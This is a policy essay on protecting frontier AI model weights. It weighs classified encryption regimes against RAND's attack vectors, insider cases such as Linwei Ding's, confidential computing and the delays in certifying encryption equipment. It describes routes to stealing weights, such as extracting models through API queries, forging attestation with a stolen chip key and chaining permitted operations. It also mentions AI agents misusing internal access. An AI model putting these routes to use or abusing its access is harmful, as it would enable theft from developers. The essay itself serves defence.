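The AI-specific attacks have the least in common with anything in the classified world. A state can become a customer, send a model a great many questions and train a copy on the answers. It can also try to calculate the weights from the answers. Researchers have extracted one component, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models through ordinary access. RAND's experts couldn't agree whether extracting a whole model this way is very easy or obviously infeasible. Encrypting the traffic doesn't stop either attack, because the attacker is its intended recipient.

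Isolated networks sometimes contact the internet by accident. Many Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test for any contact with the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended contacts occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. That is a reason to be careful about claims that classified practice as a whole would close the gaps that encryption leaves.

A count of vectors doesn't show how often attackers use each one. RAND's scores, which rate each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, provide a rough correction. A 4 means a 60 to 80 per cent chance that a single operation succeeds, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. For OC4, the class for ordinary state operations, 18 vectors score 4 or 5. Encryption leaves 14 of them open, hinders three and stops one.

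The scores are for a victim with only the security of an average technology company, so they overstate the risk to a well-defended AI company. They are also rounded expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about states. The pattern is probably more reliable than the numbers, and it doesn't support using the encryption regimes as the benchmark. RAND gives even OC5 only a 3 for finding weaknesses in the encryption or authentication. Replacing decent commercial encryption with approved encryption would mostly strengthen the part of the system that attackers already find hardest to break.

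### The objection that the threats differ

A critic could use these results to argue that the benchmark is wrong. The regimes protect long-lived secrets from outsiders, while weights are short-lived, always decrypted, and exposed to people and programs inside the company. On this view, a company that adopts the regimes spends its money defending against the wrong attacker.

The attackers are often the same in both cases. The intelligence services that NSA worries about are the ones that would run an OC4 or OC5 operation against an AI company, and they have shown the necessary patience with other valuable designs. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone, and China stole many of the plans. The theft shows that such states will go after expensive technical files, but it also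 adds to the doubts about the government's own security methods.

The reply is stronger on the attack routes. Eavesdropping scores a 4 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5, so a company that sent unencrypted weights over a leased fibre would give a state one of its easiest ways to steal them. Stolen or discarded storage is also a real risk. RAND mentions companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them, and a training cluster wears out a lot of drives.

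Ordinary commercial encryption has also failed in ways that would matter here. In 2015 researchers disclosed Logjam, a weakness in a widely used method of key agreement, which they suspected left a significant share of the world's secure web connections, VPNs and remote logins open to state-level attackers. NSA's head start over commercial users is well documented in the case of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful codebreaking technique. IBM discovered it by 1974, but NSA already knew it well and used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard. The public didn't learn of the technique until the late 1980s, so companies that used the standard before then were protected without knowing why.

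The critic can answer that the suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG are not isolated. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the devices it sold to other governments. The export version of TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, had a backdoor that cut the key to 32 bits. The backdoor dated from 1995 and became public only in 2023. An American AI company may reasonably expect better treatment from NSA than those customers got, but a foreign company has less reason to. This weakens the case for making US rules a benchmark for everyone.

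Encryption also changes which secret the company has to protect. Instead of guarding two terabytes of weights wherever they travel, the company mainly has to guard a 256-bit key, which at 32 bytes is about 60 billion times smaller. This helps greatly if the key stays in a few well-protected devices. But a key is small enough to write on a note or to leak through a side channel, a route that many experts consider too slow for the weights. A state that has already recorded the encrypted weights or stolen the drive needs only the key, or two keys if the company follows the Rule of Two.

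The reply holds only where weights cross a link that the company doesn't control or rest on hardware that someone could carry away. There the company faces the same threat as an agency, and approved encryption is a sensible minimum. A developer that trains in one region and serves customers from twenty has many such links to protect. One that keeps its weights in a single building gains almost nothing from approved link encryption for the weights, though it might still want such encryption for its researchers' messages.

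The objection holds for the rest of RAND's list, which is most of it. RAND points out that extra spending on defending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so a stronger cipher can't compensate for a bribed administrator or a compromised software library. Agencies don't expect it to, since they also rely on clearances, guards and accredited buildings to keep the enemy away from the decrypted data.

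## Checking the thefts that encryption does not stop: staff, workstations and running chips

To protect its decrypted weights from theft, a company first has to know where they are. The list of places is fairly short, because every machine that loads the weights goes through the same few steps.

### Where the weights are readable

Suppose a server that answers customers' questions restarts. Its accelerators have lost everything in memory, so it has to reload the two-terabyte model from encrypted storage. To decrypt the file, it gets a key from a key service, a guarded system that holds the company's keys and checks who is asking for them.

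Such services commonly use two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key, which never leaves the service's own hardware, encrypts the data key. The server logs in to the service and sends the encrypted data key, and the service returns the decrypted key. The server then decrypts the file in pieces and passes them to the accelerators, where they stay until the next restart.

| Place | What is readable there | For how long | Who can read it while the encryption works perfectly |
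|---|---|---|---|
| Key service | The data key | Moments, at each request | Anyone who can log in as an approved machine or change the list of approved machines |
| Host memory, in the ordinary server that the accelerators plug into | The data key and pieces of the weights | Minutes, or longer if the software keeps a copy | The server's administrators, and any program that gains their rights |
| Accelerator memory | The weights | Days or weeks | Much the same people, unless the chip uses confidential computing |
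| An authorised user's session | Whatever that user may open | As long as the user stays logged in | The user, and anyone who controls the user's computer |

People who ask for certified key-storage hardware usually want to protect the master key, and good hardware does, but a thief doesn't need that key. A thief who logs in as an approved server gets the data key from a service that is working as designed. If a company runs 500 copies of a model and each restarts about once a week, the service answers about 70 legitimate requests a day, and the thief only has to add one more.

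The login system also has keys, which it uses to sign a digital pass for each user or machine. The company's other systems accept any pass with a valid signature, so somebody who steals the signing key can make a pass for whichever account has the right access, without knowing any passwords. If a company follows the Rule of Two for its weights but gives its login keys ordinary protection, a competent thief will start with the login keys.

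RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and deployments where another organisation runs the model. The same four places exist in all five, but different people can reach them. In the last setting, for example, the server's administrators work for the other organisation.

RAND points out that most uses of the weights don't require free access to the whole file. This seems to hold even in research, which looks like the hardest setting to secure because researchers want to open models up and change them. A researcher who wants to know what happens when one layer changes can send the change to a program that holds the weights and get back only the result. A company that builds such programs can remove most of its staff from the last row of the table.

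### Thefts through permitted access

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

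Reports differ on how much was taken. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit cites a 2025 indictment covering more than 1,000 files and trial evidence of more than 2,000 pages.

No encryption of Google's storage or network links could have prevented Ding's theft. His job entitled him to read the files, so any encryption had to let him. An encrypted connection to his personal account would only have hidden the contents from outsiders.

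Ding took designs, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he took weights. His uploads ran for 346 days. To steal a two-terabyte model by the same method over the same period, someone with read access would have to upload about 5.8 gigabytes a day, roughly the size of a long high-definition film. That might not stand out in a company whose engineers move large files all day.

RAND suggests, as one option for research servers, capping outgoing data at 400 kilobytes an hour. Over the same 346 days, that cap would have let out at most 3.3 gigabytes, about one six-hundredth of the model. It would barely have slowed Ding, because two thousand pages, even as images of 100 kilobytes each, could be sent out in three weeks. A limit on outgoing data can therefore protect weights from a patient insider while doing little to protect the designs and methods behind them.

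Ding also got round a physical check. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his Google identification card several times to make it seem that he was at the office. A card reader records only that a card is present, so a rule requiring a colleague to be with him would have been harder to evade this way.

Outsiders can get the same access by taking over an employee's computer. Spyware on an employee's device can capture whatever the employee views, because the data has already been decrypted. RAND describes Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing messages to compromise trade secrets at leading American companies, including Google. According to a 2010 *Wired* report that RAND cites, the hackers could alter source code. In the Triangulation attack, somebody infected the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky with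 spyware. RAND takes this as evidence that even firms that prioritize security have such weaknesses.

For this reason, measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders, as RAND notes. But RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company could meet SL2, with its weights encrypted under 256-bit keys, and still have no specific defence against an engineer like Ding.

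Contractors' access can also be misused. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models, describes reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The group reportedly got in through a third-party contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched the limited programme for which it had released the model. The essay doesn't claim that anyone took the weights. Unauthorised use is a smaller loss than theft of the weights, because a company can close an account but can't recall a copied file. Encrypting the weights would not have stopped the group, because anyone with a valid login can use the model.

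So the case is weak evidence about the theft of weights, but better evidence about how companies manage outside access. It would worry anyone mainly concerned about a dangerous capability reaching the wrong people. According to the same essay, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Insiders can also be AI agents, which could misuse their access to a company's internal systems.

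### What agencies put around the encryption

A defender of the classified benchmark can fairly reply that agencies have other ways to control their own staff. They investigate people before clearing them, divide secrets into compartments so that a clearance alone doesn't open every file, and require two people for the most sensitive tasks. They also monitor what cleared staff do on their systems. An executive order obliges organisations that handle classified information to run insider-threat programmes, according to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft standard. These programmes combine technical records with other signs, such as continuing disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues, which NIST says often precede some types of insider crime.

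The objection therefore applies only to a benchmark that copies the encryption and omits the rest of the regime. Many proposals are worded loosely enough to allow that, but the fault lies in the proposals. A company that adopted the whole regime would have had several chances to catch Ding. It would have required him to report foreign contacts and outside jobs. Mint reports that he was offered a post as chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, took part in investor meetings, and later founded a company. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither firm. He might have lied on a form too, but a false answer gives a security team something to check and a reason to cut off access.

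The agencies' own record with the full package is not good enough to settle the matter. RAND cites a 2017 *New York Times* report on a breach that had shaken NSA "to its core", and a *Washington Post* report from the same year that WikiLeaks said it had obtained a trove of CIA hacking tools. Other notes in the RAND report are further evidence, because they cite figures the *Washington Post* had printed for the secret American intelligence budget, $52.6 billion, and for offensive cyber-operations in 2011, of which it counted 231.

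These failures show that classified treatment does not reliably keep secrets from leaving with the people who handle them. They don't prove that clearances are useless, because the public hears about leaks but rarely about the applicants whom investigators turned away or the clerks who decided that leaking was too risky. Nobody outside the agencies can work out a failure rate from newspaper stories.

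Insider controls should work better for weights than for intelligence reports. An analyst has to read a report to do the job, so the agency must give the secret to someone who might steal it. Almost nobody needs to read weights, and a company can let people work with a model without letting them see or copy the file. The two-person rule is also more practical for weights, because exporting a finished model's weights should be rare, while analysts open documents too often to have a second person present each time.

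Encryption can even help to enforce the rule. Thiergart and colleagues want technical enforcement by methods such as splitting a key between people. Suppose a company wants any two of its five custodians to be able to rebuild the data key K, but no one alone. It draws a straight line that has height K at zero and a random slope, and gives each custodian a different point on the line. Two points fix the line, and so reveal K. One point is useless, because for every possible value of K there is a line that passes through it. (Real schemes do this arithmetic in a finite number system, so that one point doesn't make any value likelier than another.)

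The method has two limits. Once two custodians have rebuilt the key, it sits in a machine's memory like any other key. Two people also can't sensibly approve 70 automatic restarts a day, because after a week they would be approving them without looking. The method suits exports, backups and changes to the code that handles weights, which need a real decision.

Two custodians might also collude, so NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty. Suppose a foreign service has recruited two of a company's 20 custodians. If custodians choose their own partners, the two can sign an export together on the first day. If the company draws pairs at random, only one of the 190 possible pairs consists of both recruits. At ten exports a year, it would take an average of 19 years for them to be paired, and by then the company would probably have noticed something or the recruits would have left.

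### What a private company can copy

An agency has legal powers over its staff that an employer lacks, though the differences are not equally large for every measure.

| Measure | What an agency does | What a company can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Investigates with government powers and records | Require a long disclosure form, check lawful private sources, interview referees | No access to intelligence files |
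| Nationality rules | Normally clears only citizens | Little, unless a government contract demands it | Discrimination law |
| Compartments | Limits people to the secrets that their work needs | The same | Slower research |
| Two-person rule | Requires two cleared people for some tasks | The same | Staff time |
| Monitoring | Watches cleared staff at work and asks about their lives outside it | Watch company systems, ask for reports of travel and foreign contacts | State privacy laws |
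| Punishment | Refers leakers for prosecution under secrecy laws | Dismiss, sue, refer for prosecution as trade-secret theft | Proof, and short sentences |

Thiergart and colleagues have worked out a detailed private version. They sort every job into five sensitivity levels by how close it comes to the protected models. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their referees. The fifth is for custodians of the weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

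They call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and they doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. Their doubt is reasonable, because a foreign service that places or recruits an employee will make sure that the employee's public record looks clean, and any evidence against that person is in files that a private investigator can't open.

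The law limits how companies can vet and monitor their staff. Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy and background-report statutes, and Illinois's statute on biometric data, as open questions for monitoring. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard. Federal law bars most private employers from screening applicants with lie-detector tests, which some US intelligence agencies use. A company can still run a serious programme, but it can't lawfully deliver "clearance-equivalent" vetting by itself.

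Ding's case shows how weak the threat of punishment can be. He was convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the judge threw out part of the conviction because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood. The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, but sentenced Ding to only a day less than a year, which was still above the standard range of zero to six months.

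Ding's appeal is pending, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A recruit who expects a large reward abroad might accept a year in prison. This is perhaps the strongest practical argument for Arnold's proposal to classify the riskiest models, since classification would change the law that applies to the thief as well as the rules for the company.

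Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged human-intelligence methods highly feasible for stealing know-how at all five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Because know-how is harder to contain than weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect securing it to conflict more with productivity. To protect only its weights, a company could put a few dozen people under strict rules, but to protect its research as well, it would have to restrict the travel and conversations of most of its scientists.

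Technical controls are easier to adopt, and at least one company has begun adopting them. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a rule that lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. The company also limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit in its network rather than in hardware, as SL4 specifies.

### Confidential computing and its limits

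Vetting reduces the number of people who might abuse access to a running server. Confidential computing is meant to make that access useless by keeping the people who run the machine out of host and accelerator memory. Experts disagreed about much of RAND's scale but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND still considered it too immature for production use.

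The process starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. After that it runs roughly as follows.

1. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the firmware and settings that it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a protected key and sends the signed report to the company's key service. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. The key service checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version.
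4. If both checks pass, the service sends the data key in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the host can't read, and encrypts whatever it sends back through the host.

The thief who had stolen a server's login can no longer get the key with it alone, because the key service also requires a report from an approved chip running approved code. If the thief uses such a chip, the weights stay inside it. The night-time restart still works without anybody present, and an administrator with full control of the host sees only encrypted data. Of all the measures in this section, this one gives the most protection to the first three places in the table of where weights are readable.

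Current products fall short of the description. Thiergart and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the host's main processor rather than being controlled by the accelerator itself. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights even if the accelerator has no flaw. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does not require the owner to trust the main processor, but commercial products work differently.

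The approved code is another weak point. Attestation proves that the chip runs the version on the list, but it doesn't prove that this version is safe. Researchers change their code constantly, and every change alters the fingerprint, so somebody has to approve a new one. An insider can get a few malicious lines approved if the reviewer misses them.

Thiergart and colleagues warn about attacks that combine operations that are each harmless and permitted. For example, an AI workload needs to copy blocks of memory and write results to the host, but someone who controls the order of these operations could use them to send out the weights. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The remedies under study are to have the firmware accept only approved sequences of operations, or to fuse many small operations into a few large ones that engineers have checked in advance.

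Physical attack is the largest gap, because the manufacturers' threat models exclude it. That choice makes sense for most of their customers. A bank that rents accelerators from a cloud provider mainly fears the provider's software and administrators, and it trusts the provider's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. Protection against someone with tools and time would need sensors, stronger memory encryption and tamper-proof packaging, which would make the hardware more expensive or slower for every customer. The most exposed part is often the server's ordinary memory, because it sits in separate modules and a person can reach the wiring that connects them to the processor. An accelerator's memory is harder to reach because it is usually in the same package as the chip.

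The exclusion is more serious for model weights, and guards solve only part of the problem. The signed report in step 2 can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret. Suppose a thief buys one genuine machine on the open market, takes it apart in a laboratory and extracts its key. The thief could then sign false reports that an ordinary computer is a protected chip running approved code. A key service that accepted any genuine chip would send the data key to that computer. The thief would still need access to the key service and a copy of the encrypted weights, but would never have to enter the victim's building.

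The company can defend itself by accepting reports only from chips in its own inventory, so an attacker would need access to a chip in the company's own machine rooms. Guards, cameras and the two-person rule then matter again, and a private company can copy these parts of classified practice with the least legal trouble. They don't help when the model runs on another organisation's premises, where the building's owner has both the machine and the time to work on it. Confidential computing, as manufacturers now define it, does not account for attacks by that owner.

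The field seems to regard this work as unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but the paper's disclosure does not link either item to the company's business. The module would directly answer the physical objection if somebody built one fast enough to run a frontier model.

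## Checking whether approved equipment is fast enough and available in time

Vetting and confidential computing protect weights while people and chips are using them. Stored copies and links between sites still need encryption, and a law or a customer might require approved products for both. Approval lags behind AI hardware, and critics of the classified benchmark object that a device is out of date by the time it is certified. But the lag matters most inside a training cluster, where the classified regimes probably wouldn't require encryption.

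### How long approval takes

FIPS 140-3 delays are the easiest to measure because NIST publishes its queue. NIST and the testing laboratory exchange comments on each report until NIST is satisfied, and in early 2024 this was slow. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* cites two estimates from that time. The consultancy Keypair.us put the average validation at 579 days, and SafeLogic, which sells encryption software, put the NIST stage alone at 542 days.

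The queue has become much shorter since then. In slides for a testing laboratory in October 2025, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules at NIST, estimated that about 15 people were handling them, and reported that NIST aimed to clear the queue by the middle of 2026. NIST came fairly close. Its *Modules in Process List* for 24 November 2026 has 182 modules, and only 12 were waiting for a reviewer. Eight of those had arrived within the previous four weeks. The other four are SK hynix storage drives that have waited since 2025. A review can't start until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, so an unpaid fee, rather than a lack of reviewers, may be holding up the drives.

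The review itself still takes months. NIST had been reviewing an Entrust key-storage device since 30 July, and about 50 modules were waiting for their laboratories to answer NIST's comments. SafeLogic submitted a module with quantum-resistant algorithms on 19 May 2026. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) expected the certificate before the end of the year. Six months after submission, NIST still listed the module at the comment stage.

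Modules that joined the queue earlier took longer, including some for network hardware. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks NIST's list daily, a module for Amazon's Nitro cards spent at least 377 days on the list between May 2025 and June 2026, including about 330 days before its review began. An Intel module, apparently also for a network card, took at least 341 days by the same count.

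Laboratory testing comes before these stages. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 233 modules in testing in June 2026, including one that had been there since August 2024. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* gives 18 to 30 months for the whole process, from the vendor's first steps to the certificate. Keyfactor sells security software, and its estimate may partly reflect the longer queues of earlier years.

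Nvidia has released a new generation of accelerators about every two years, usually with an upgraded version in between, and its network cards have kept pace. By Keyfactor's estimate, a card maker that started validation on release day would get its certificate at about the time the next generation went on sale. Starting before the release would help, as would reusing the same encryption circuit in the next card, because the certificate covers the module rather than the whole card. Even so, a company that insisted on validated encryption in its network cards would often have to use the previous generation of cards.

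### The deadlines of September 2026 and January 2027

Two rule changes have made the supply of approved products harder to predict. The first concerns FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems. The remaining certificates were due to move to a "Historical List" after that date. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules keep running, but that under NIST's definition of "historical", agencies should not include them in new purchases. According to Keyfactor, agencies can keep using the modules in existing systems if NIST validated them within the last five years.

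The module that encrypted a private company's checkpoints on 20 September 2026 was just as strong on the 22nd, after the old certificates had lost their active status. But the change affected what it means for a proposal to ask for "FIPS-validated" encryption. If that means an active certificate, a company that was compliant in the summer may have to replace working equipment, and it has fewer products to choose from. Vendors had plenty of warning. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, pointed out a year ahead that they would no longer be able to use the old certificates to win new federal business.

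The second deadline applies to national security systems. From 1 January 2027, NSA requires new acquisitions for these systems to comply with CNSA 2.0 "unless otherwise noted". The exceptions are broad. A product already validated under a NIAP or CSfC profile stays approved for the life of that validation, and the profiles can set other terms. Equipment that can't support the new algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and the algorithms become mandatory a year later.

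NIAP is moving more slowly than the headline date suggests. According to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, NIAP's Policy Letter 33 requires products entering evaluation from January 2027 to meet only the older list, CNSA 1.0. The quantum-resistant list becomes compulsory for new evaluations in January 2028, and NIAP will stop posting non-compliant products in January 2029. Some products newly evaluated in 2027 will therefore probably still lack quantum-resistant key agreement, although evaluators will give priority to those that have it. Buyers who want the new algorithms will have to check each product.

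An AI company that copies the regime should therefore expect that by about 2030 it will have to replace some of the equipment it buys now. This is manageable for a firm that replaces its accelerators more often than that. If the company wants protection against quantum computers sooner, it can use a pre-shared key, which it places in both devices in advance instead of letting them agree on one over the link. NSA considers this better in the short term than unvalidated quantum-resistant algorithms. Managing such keys becomes complicated in a large network, but a company with two data centres could have a trusted employee carry a key between them.

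More private companies may soon have to use validated modules. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, directed the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's encryption standards by the end of 2030. The rule's wording will determine whether it applies to an AI company with government customers, and to which of its systems.

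### The encryptors on sale

Makers quote encryptor speeds in two ways. "Full duplex" gives the speed in each direction at once, while "aggregate" adds the two directions together. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes a Type 1 device that runs at up to 200 gigabits per second in aggregate. Viasat compares it to ten separate 10-gigabit encryptors, which is consistent with 100 gigabits per second in each direction.

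General Dynamics Mission Systems sells faster Type 1 equipment. Its TACLANE range runs from a 100-megabit device the size of a cigarette packet to a box one rack unit high that takes one or two ES400 encryption modules, each running at 400 gigabits per second in each direction. With two modules, the box reaches 800 gigabits per second each way and draws 640 watts, according to the company's *Compare TACLANE Encryptors*. The company's *TACLANE Network Encryption* gives the same top speed and describes the range as NSA-certified, but a buyer should still ask for the certificate of the particular module.

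This equipment has improved faster than its reputation suggests. The earliest model in General Dynamics Mission Systems' *History of TACLANE Timeline* ran at 10 megabits per second, and the company says the range has been in service for 25 years. Reaching 800 gigabits per second in that time means the speed doubled about every year and a half on average.

However, lead times are long. NSA awarded the contract for the 400-gigabit module in May 2022, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022). The company's comparison chart, which has a 2025 copyright, now includes the module. Meanwhile, NVIDIA's *Validated and Supported Cables and Modules* covers 800-gigabit connections for the ConnectX-9 network card and a pre-release version at 1.6 terabits, which is twice the speed of the fastest TACLANE box.

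An ordinary AI company can't buy Type 1 equipment or have its own design certified. NSA says its certification process is for developments "intended specifically for government use or control", and it doesn't accept direct requests from commercial vendors to validate their products. A company would need a government customer or sponsor with a reason to protect its weights. A defence contract for one classified system might not be enough to let the company use Type 1 devices on its commercial network.

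General Dynamics marks all but one of the encryptors on its chart as controlled cryptographic items (CCI), which means that the holder must account for each device and control who can get at it. The exception is the 100-megabit TACLANE-C175N, which protects information only up to Secret. Defense Advancement's *High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor Receives NSA Certification* describes the C175N's lighter handling rules as suited to places where troops might have to leave a device behind. Those rules would also suit a private company, but the device is too slow.

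CSfC products are easier to get, since anybody can buy a commercial switch. NSA's *CSfC Components List* includes switches from Cisco, Aruba and Ruckus that encrypt with MACsec, but it gives software versions and certification dates rather than speeds. Cisco sells some of the listed Catalyst 9500X and 9600X models with 400-gigabit ports. A buyer would have to ask whether they encrypt at full speed in the configuration the laboratory tested. Under the Rule of Two, each end of the link also needs a second, independent device, and the slower of the two limits the link's speed.

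The choice of approved products can also shrink without warning. An earlier copy of NSA's list had one authentication server, a Cisco product that checks which devices may join a network, but a 2026 copy has none. An agency whose design calls for such a server would have to find an alternative or ask NSA for a deviation.

### One checkpoint and 100,000 accelerators

Whether these speeds are enough depends on what the company wants to encrypt. Suppose it has to copy a 10-terabyte checkpoint, which is 80 terabits, to another site. Through an encryptor that runs at 200 gigabits per second in that direction, the copy takes 400 seconds, or under seven minutes.

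Now suppose the company instead wants to encrypt all the traffic on a training cluster's fabric, the network that joins its accelerators. If 100,000 accelerators each have 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, the total is 80 petabits per second, which would take 400,000 of the same encryptors. The table repeats both calculations for equipment now on sale, assuming that the fibre and storage can keep up.

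| Type 1 encryptor | Speed each way | Time to send a 10 TB checkpoint | Devices needed for the whole fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-C175N | 100 Mb/s | 9 days | 800 million |
| TACLANE-10G | 10 Gb/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 million |
| Viasat KG-142 | 100 Gb/s | 13 minutes | 800,000 |
| TACLANE with two ES100 modules | 200 Gb/s | 7 minutes | 400,000 |
| TACLANE with two ES400 modules | 800 Gb/s | 100 seconds | 100,000 |

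Most of this equipment is fast enough for the link between sites. A company that sent a full checkpoint every hour would use the KG-142 less than a quarter of the time. Even the 10-gigabit device, which is very slow by the standards of a modern cluster, could send ten checkpoints a day. The KG-142 could send a finished two-terabyte model to 20 regions in less than an hour, although each region would need its own device to decrypt the traffic.

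The fabric is much harder to encrypt this way. The fastest box today is only as fast as one accelerator's connection, so the cluster would need one box per accelerator. At 640 watts each, the boxes would draw 64 megawatts. On the rough assumption that each accelerator uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, encryption would add almost a third to the cluster's power. The boxes would fill about 2,400 racks, and staff would have to account for each one as a controlled item. If the accelerators moved to 1.6-terabit connections, these numbers would double.

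The company would have to buy enough encryptors to handle peak traffic, not just average traffic. Accelerators that train one model tend to exchange results at the same moment, and the whole cluster waits for the slowest of them.

The realistic way to encrypt a fabric is to build the encryption into the network cards, as Amazon and Intel did with modules that spent about a year in NIST's queue. The objection that approval is slow is strong here, because the choice is between an older card that has been validated and a newer one without a certificate.

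Training one model across two sites falls between these cases. Suppose the company gives the connection between the sites 800 terabits per second, one per cent of the fabric's total capacity. It would need 1,000 of the fastest Type 1 boxes at each end, which is expensive but not unreasonable for a company that has just bought 100,000 accelerators. Approved equipment can comfortably handle a checkpoint transfer, but that doesn't hold for every link between sites.

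### Traffic inside a perimeter

An agency would not normally need an encryptor on every cable either. Classified networks may carry unencrypted traffic between machines inside an approved perimeter, where locks, guards and cleared staff keep unauthorized people away from the cables. The encryptor goes where the cable leaves that perimeter. NSA's published CSfC designs follow the same pattern, since none covers wired connections between machines in one room. Authorizing officials can ask for more, so a contract that includes this allowance should name the rule that applies to the site.

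A company that copied the regime faithfully would therefore build a perimeter around the cluster and put a few encryptors at its edge. Agencies don't generally require encryption of the fabric inside their own perimeters, so the rules wouldn't cripple training merely because no approved device can encrypt it.

The short distances between machines make a perimeter plausible. NVIDIA describes a transceiver for systems built on its Rubin accelerators that sends 800 gigabits per second over at most 500 metres of fibre. Links like this run within a building or between neighbouring ones, so most of the cluster's traffic can stay on site.

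The allowance for unencrypted traffic inside a building depends on control of that building. A cluster with 100,000 accelerators has parts failing every day, and the technicians who replace them work within reach of the cables. An agency would clear and supervise these technicians, but a company that rents part of a shared data centre might not even know their names. Without control of the building, unencrypted traffic is a real weakness, and the same cabling would protect the company less than it protects an agency. A standard for weights might therefore require encryption between accelerators anyway. The SL5 draft standard addresses this question.

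### Old equipment that somebody has tested

Defenders of approved products reasonably argue that the delay allows time for scrutiny. NSA notes that more security products fail through errors in implementation or configuration than through weak algorithms, and an independent laboratory may catch those errors before a customer does. NIAP has also tightened its rules on publicly known flaws. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* describes a May 2025 policy that keeps products with certain known vulnerabilities off the approved list.

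Older, approved equipment makes sense for a link between sites, because the company gives up speed it doesn't need and gets equipment that an outsider has examined. A 100-gigabit encryptor designed five years ago works as well there as a new one, provided nobody has since found a vulnerability in it.

That last condition is where slow approval can do harm. Validation applies to a particular version of a product, which the CSfC list names. Several of the listed Cisco switches run version 17.9 of Cisco's software, which a laboratory finished evaluating in 2023. If a vendor publishes a fix for a serious flaw a week after its product is certified, customers must either install it and leave the tested version behind, or wait and run a device with a publicly known flaw, which for most flaws is the worse choice.

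The regimes can bring patched versions of a product back under its certificate. An earlier copy of the CSfC list included patch level 0.2 of a product called CertAgent, certified in September 2024. A later copy has patch level 0.7, with the certification extended after a maintenance update in December 2025. That was fifteen months after the original certification, though the list doesn't show whether users had to wait that long for any particular fix.

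Attackers may also be getting faster at finding flaws. atsec reports that Anthropic's Claude is good at finding weaknesses in cryptography and has weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. HAWK isn't on NSA's list, so this isn't evidence against the approved algorithms. But if AI models can find flaws in products as easily, strictly following an approval process that takes a year to approve a patch will become more dangerous.

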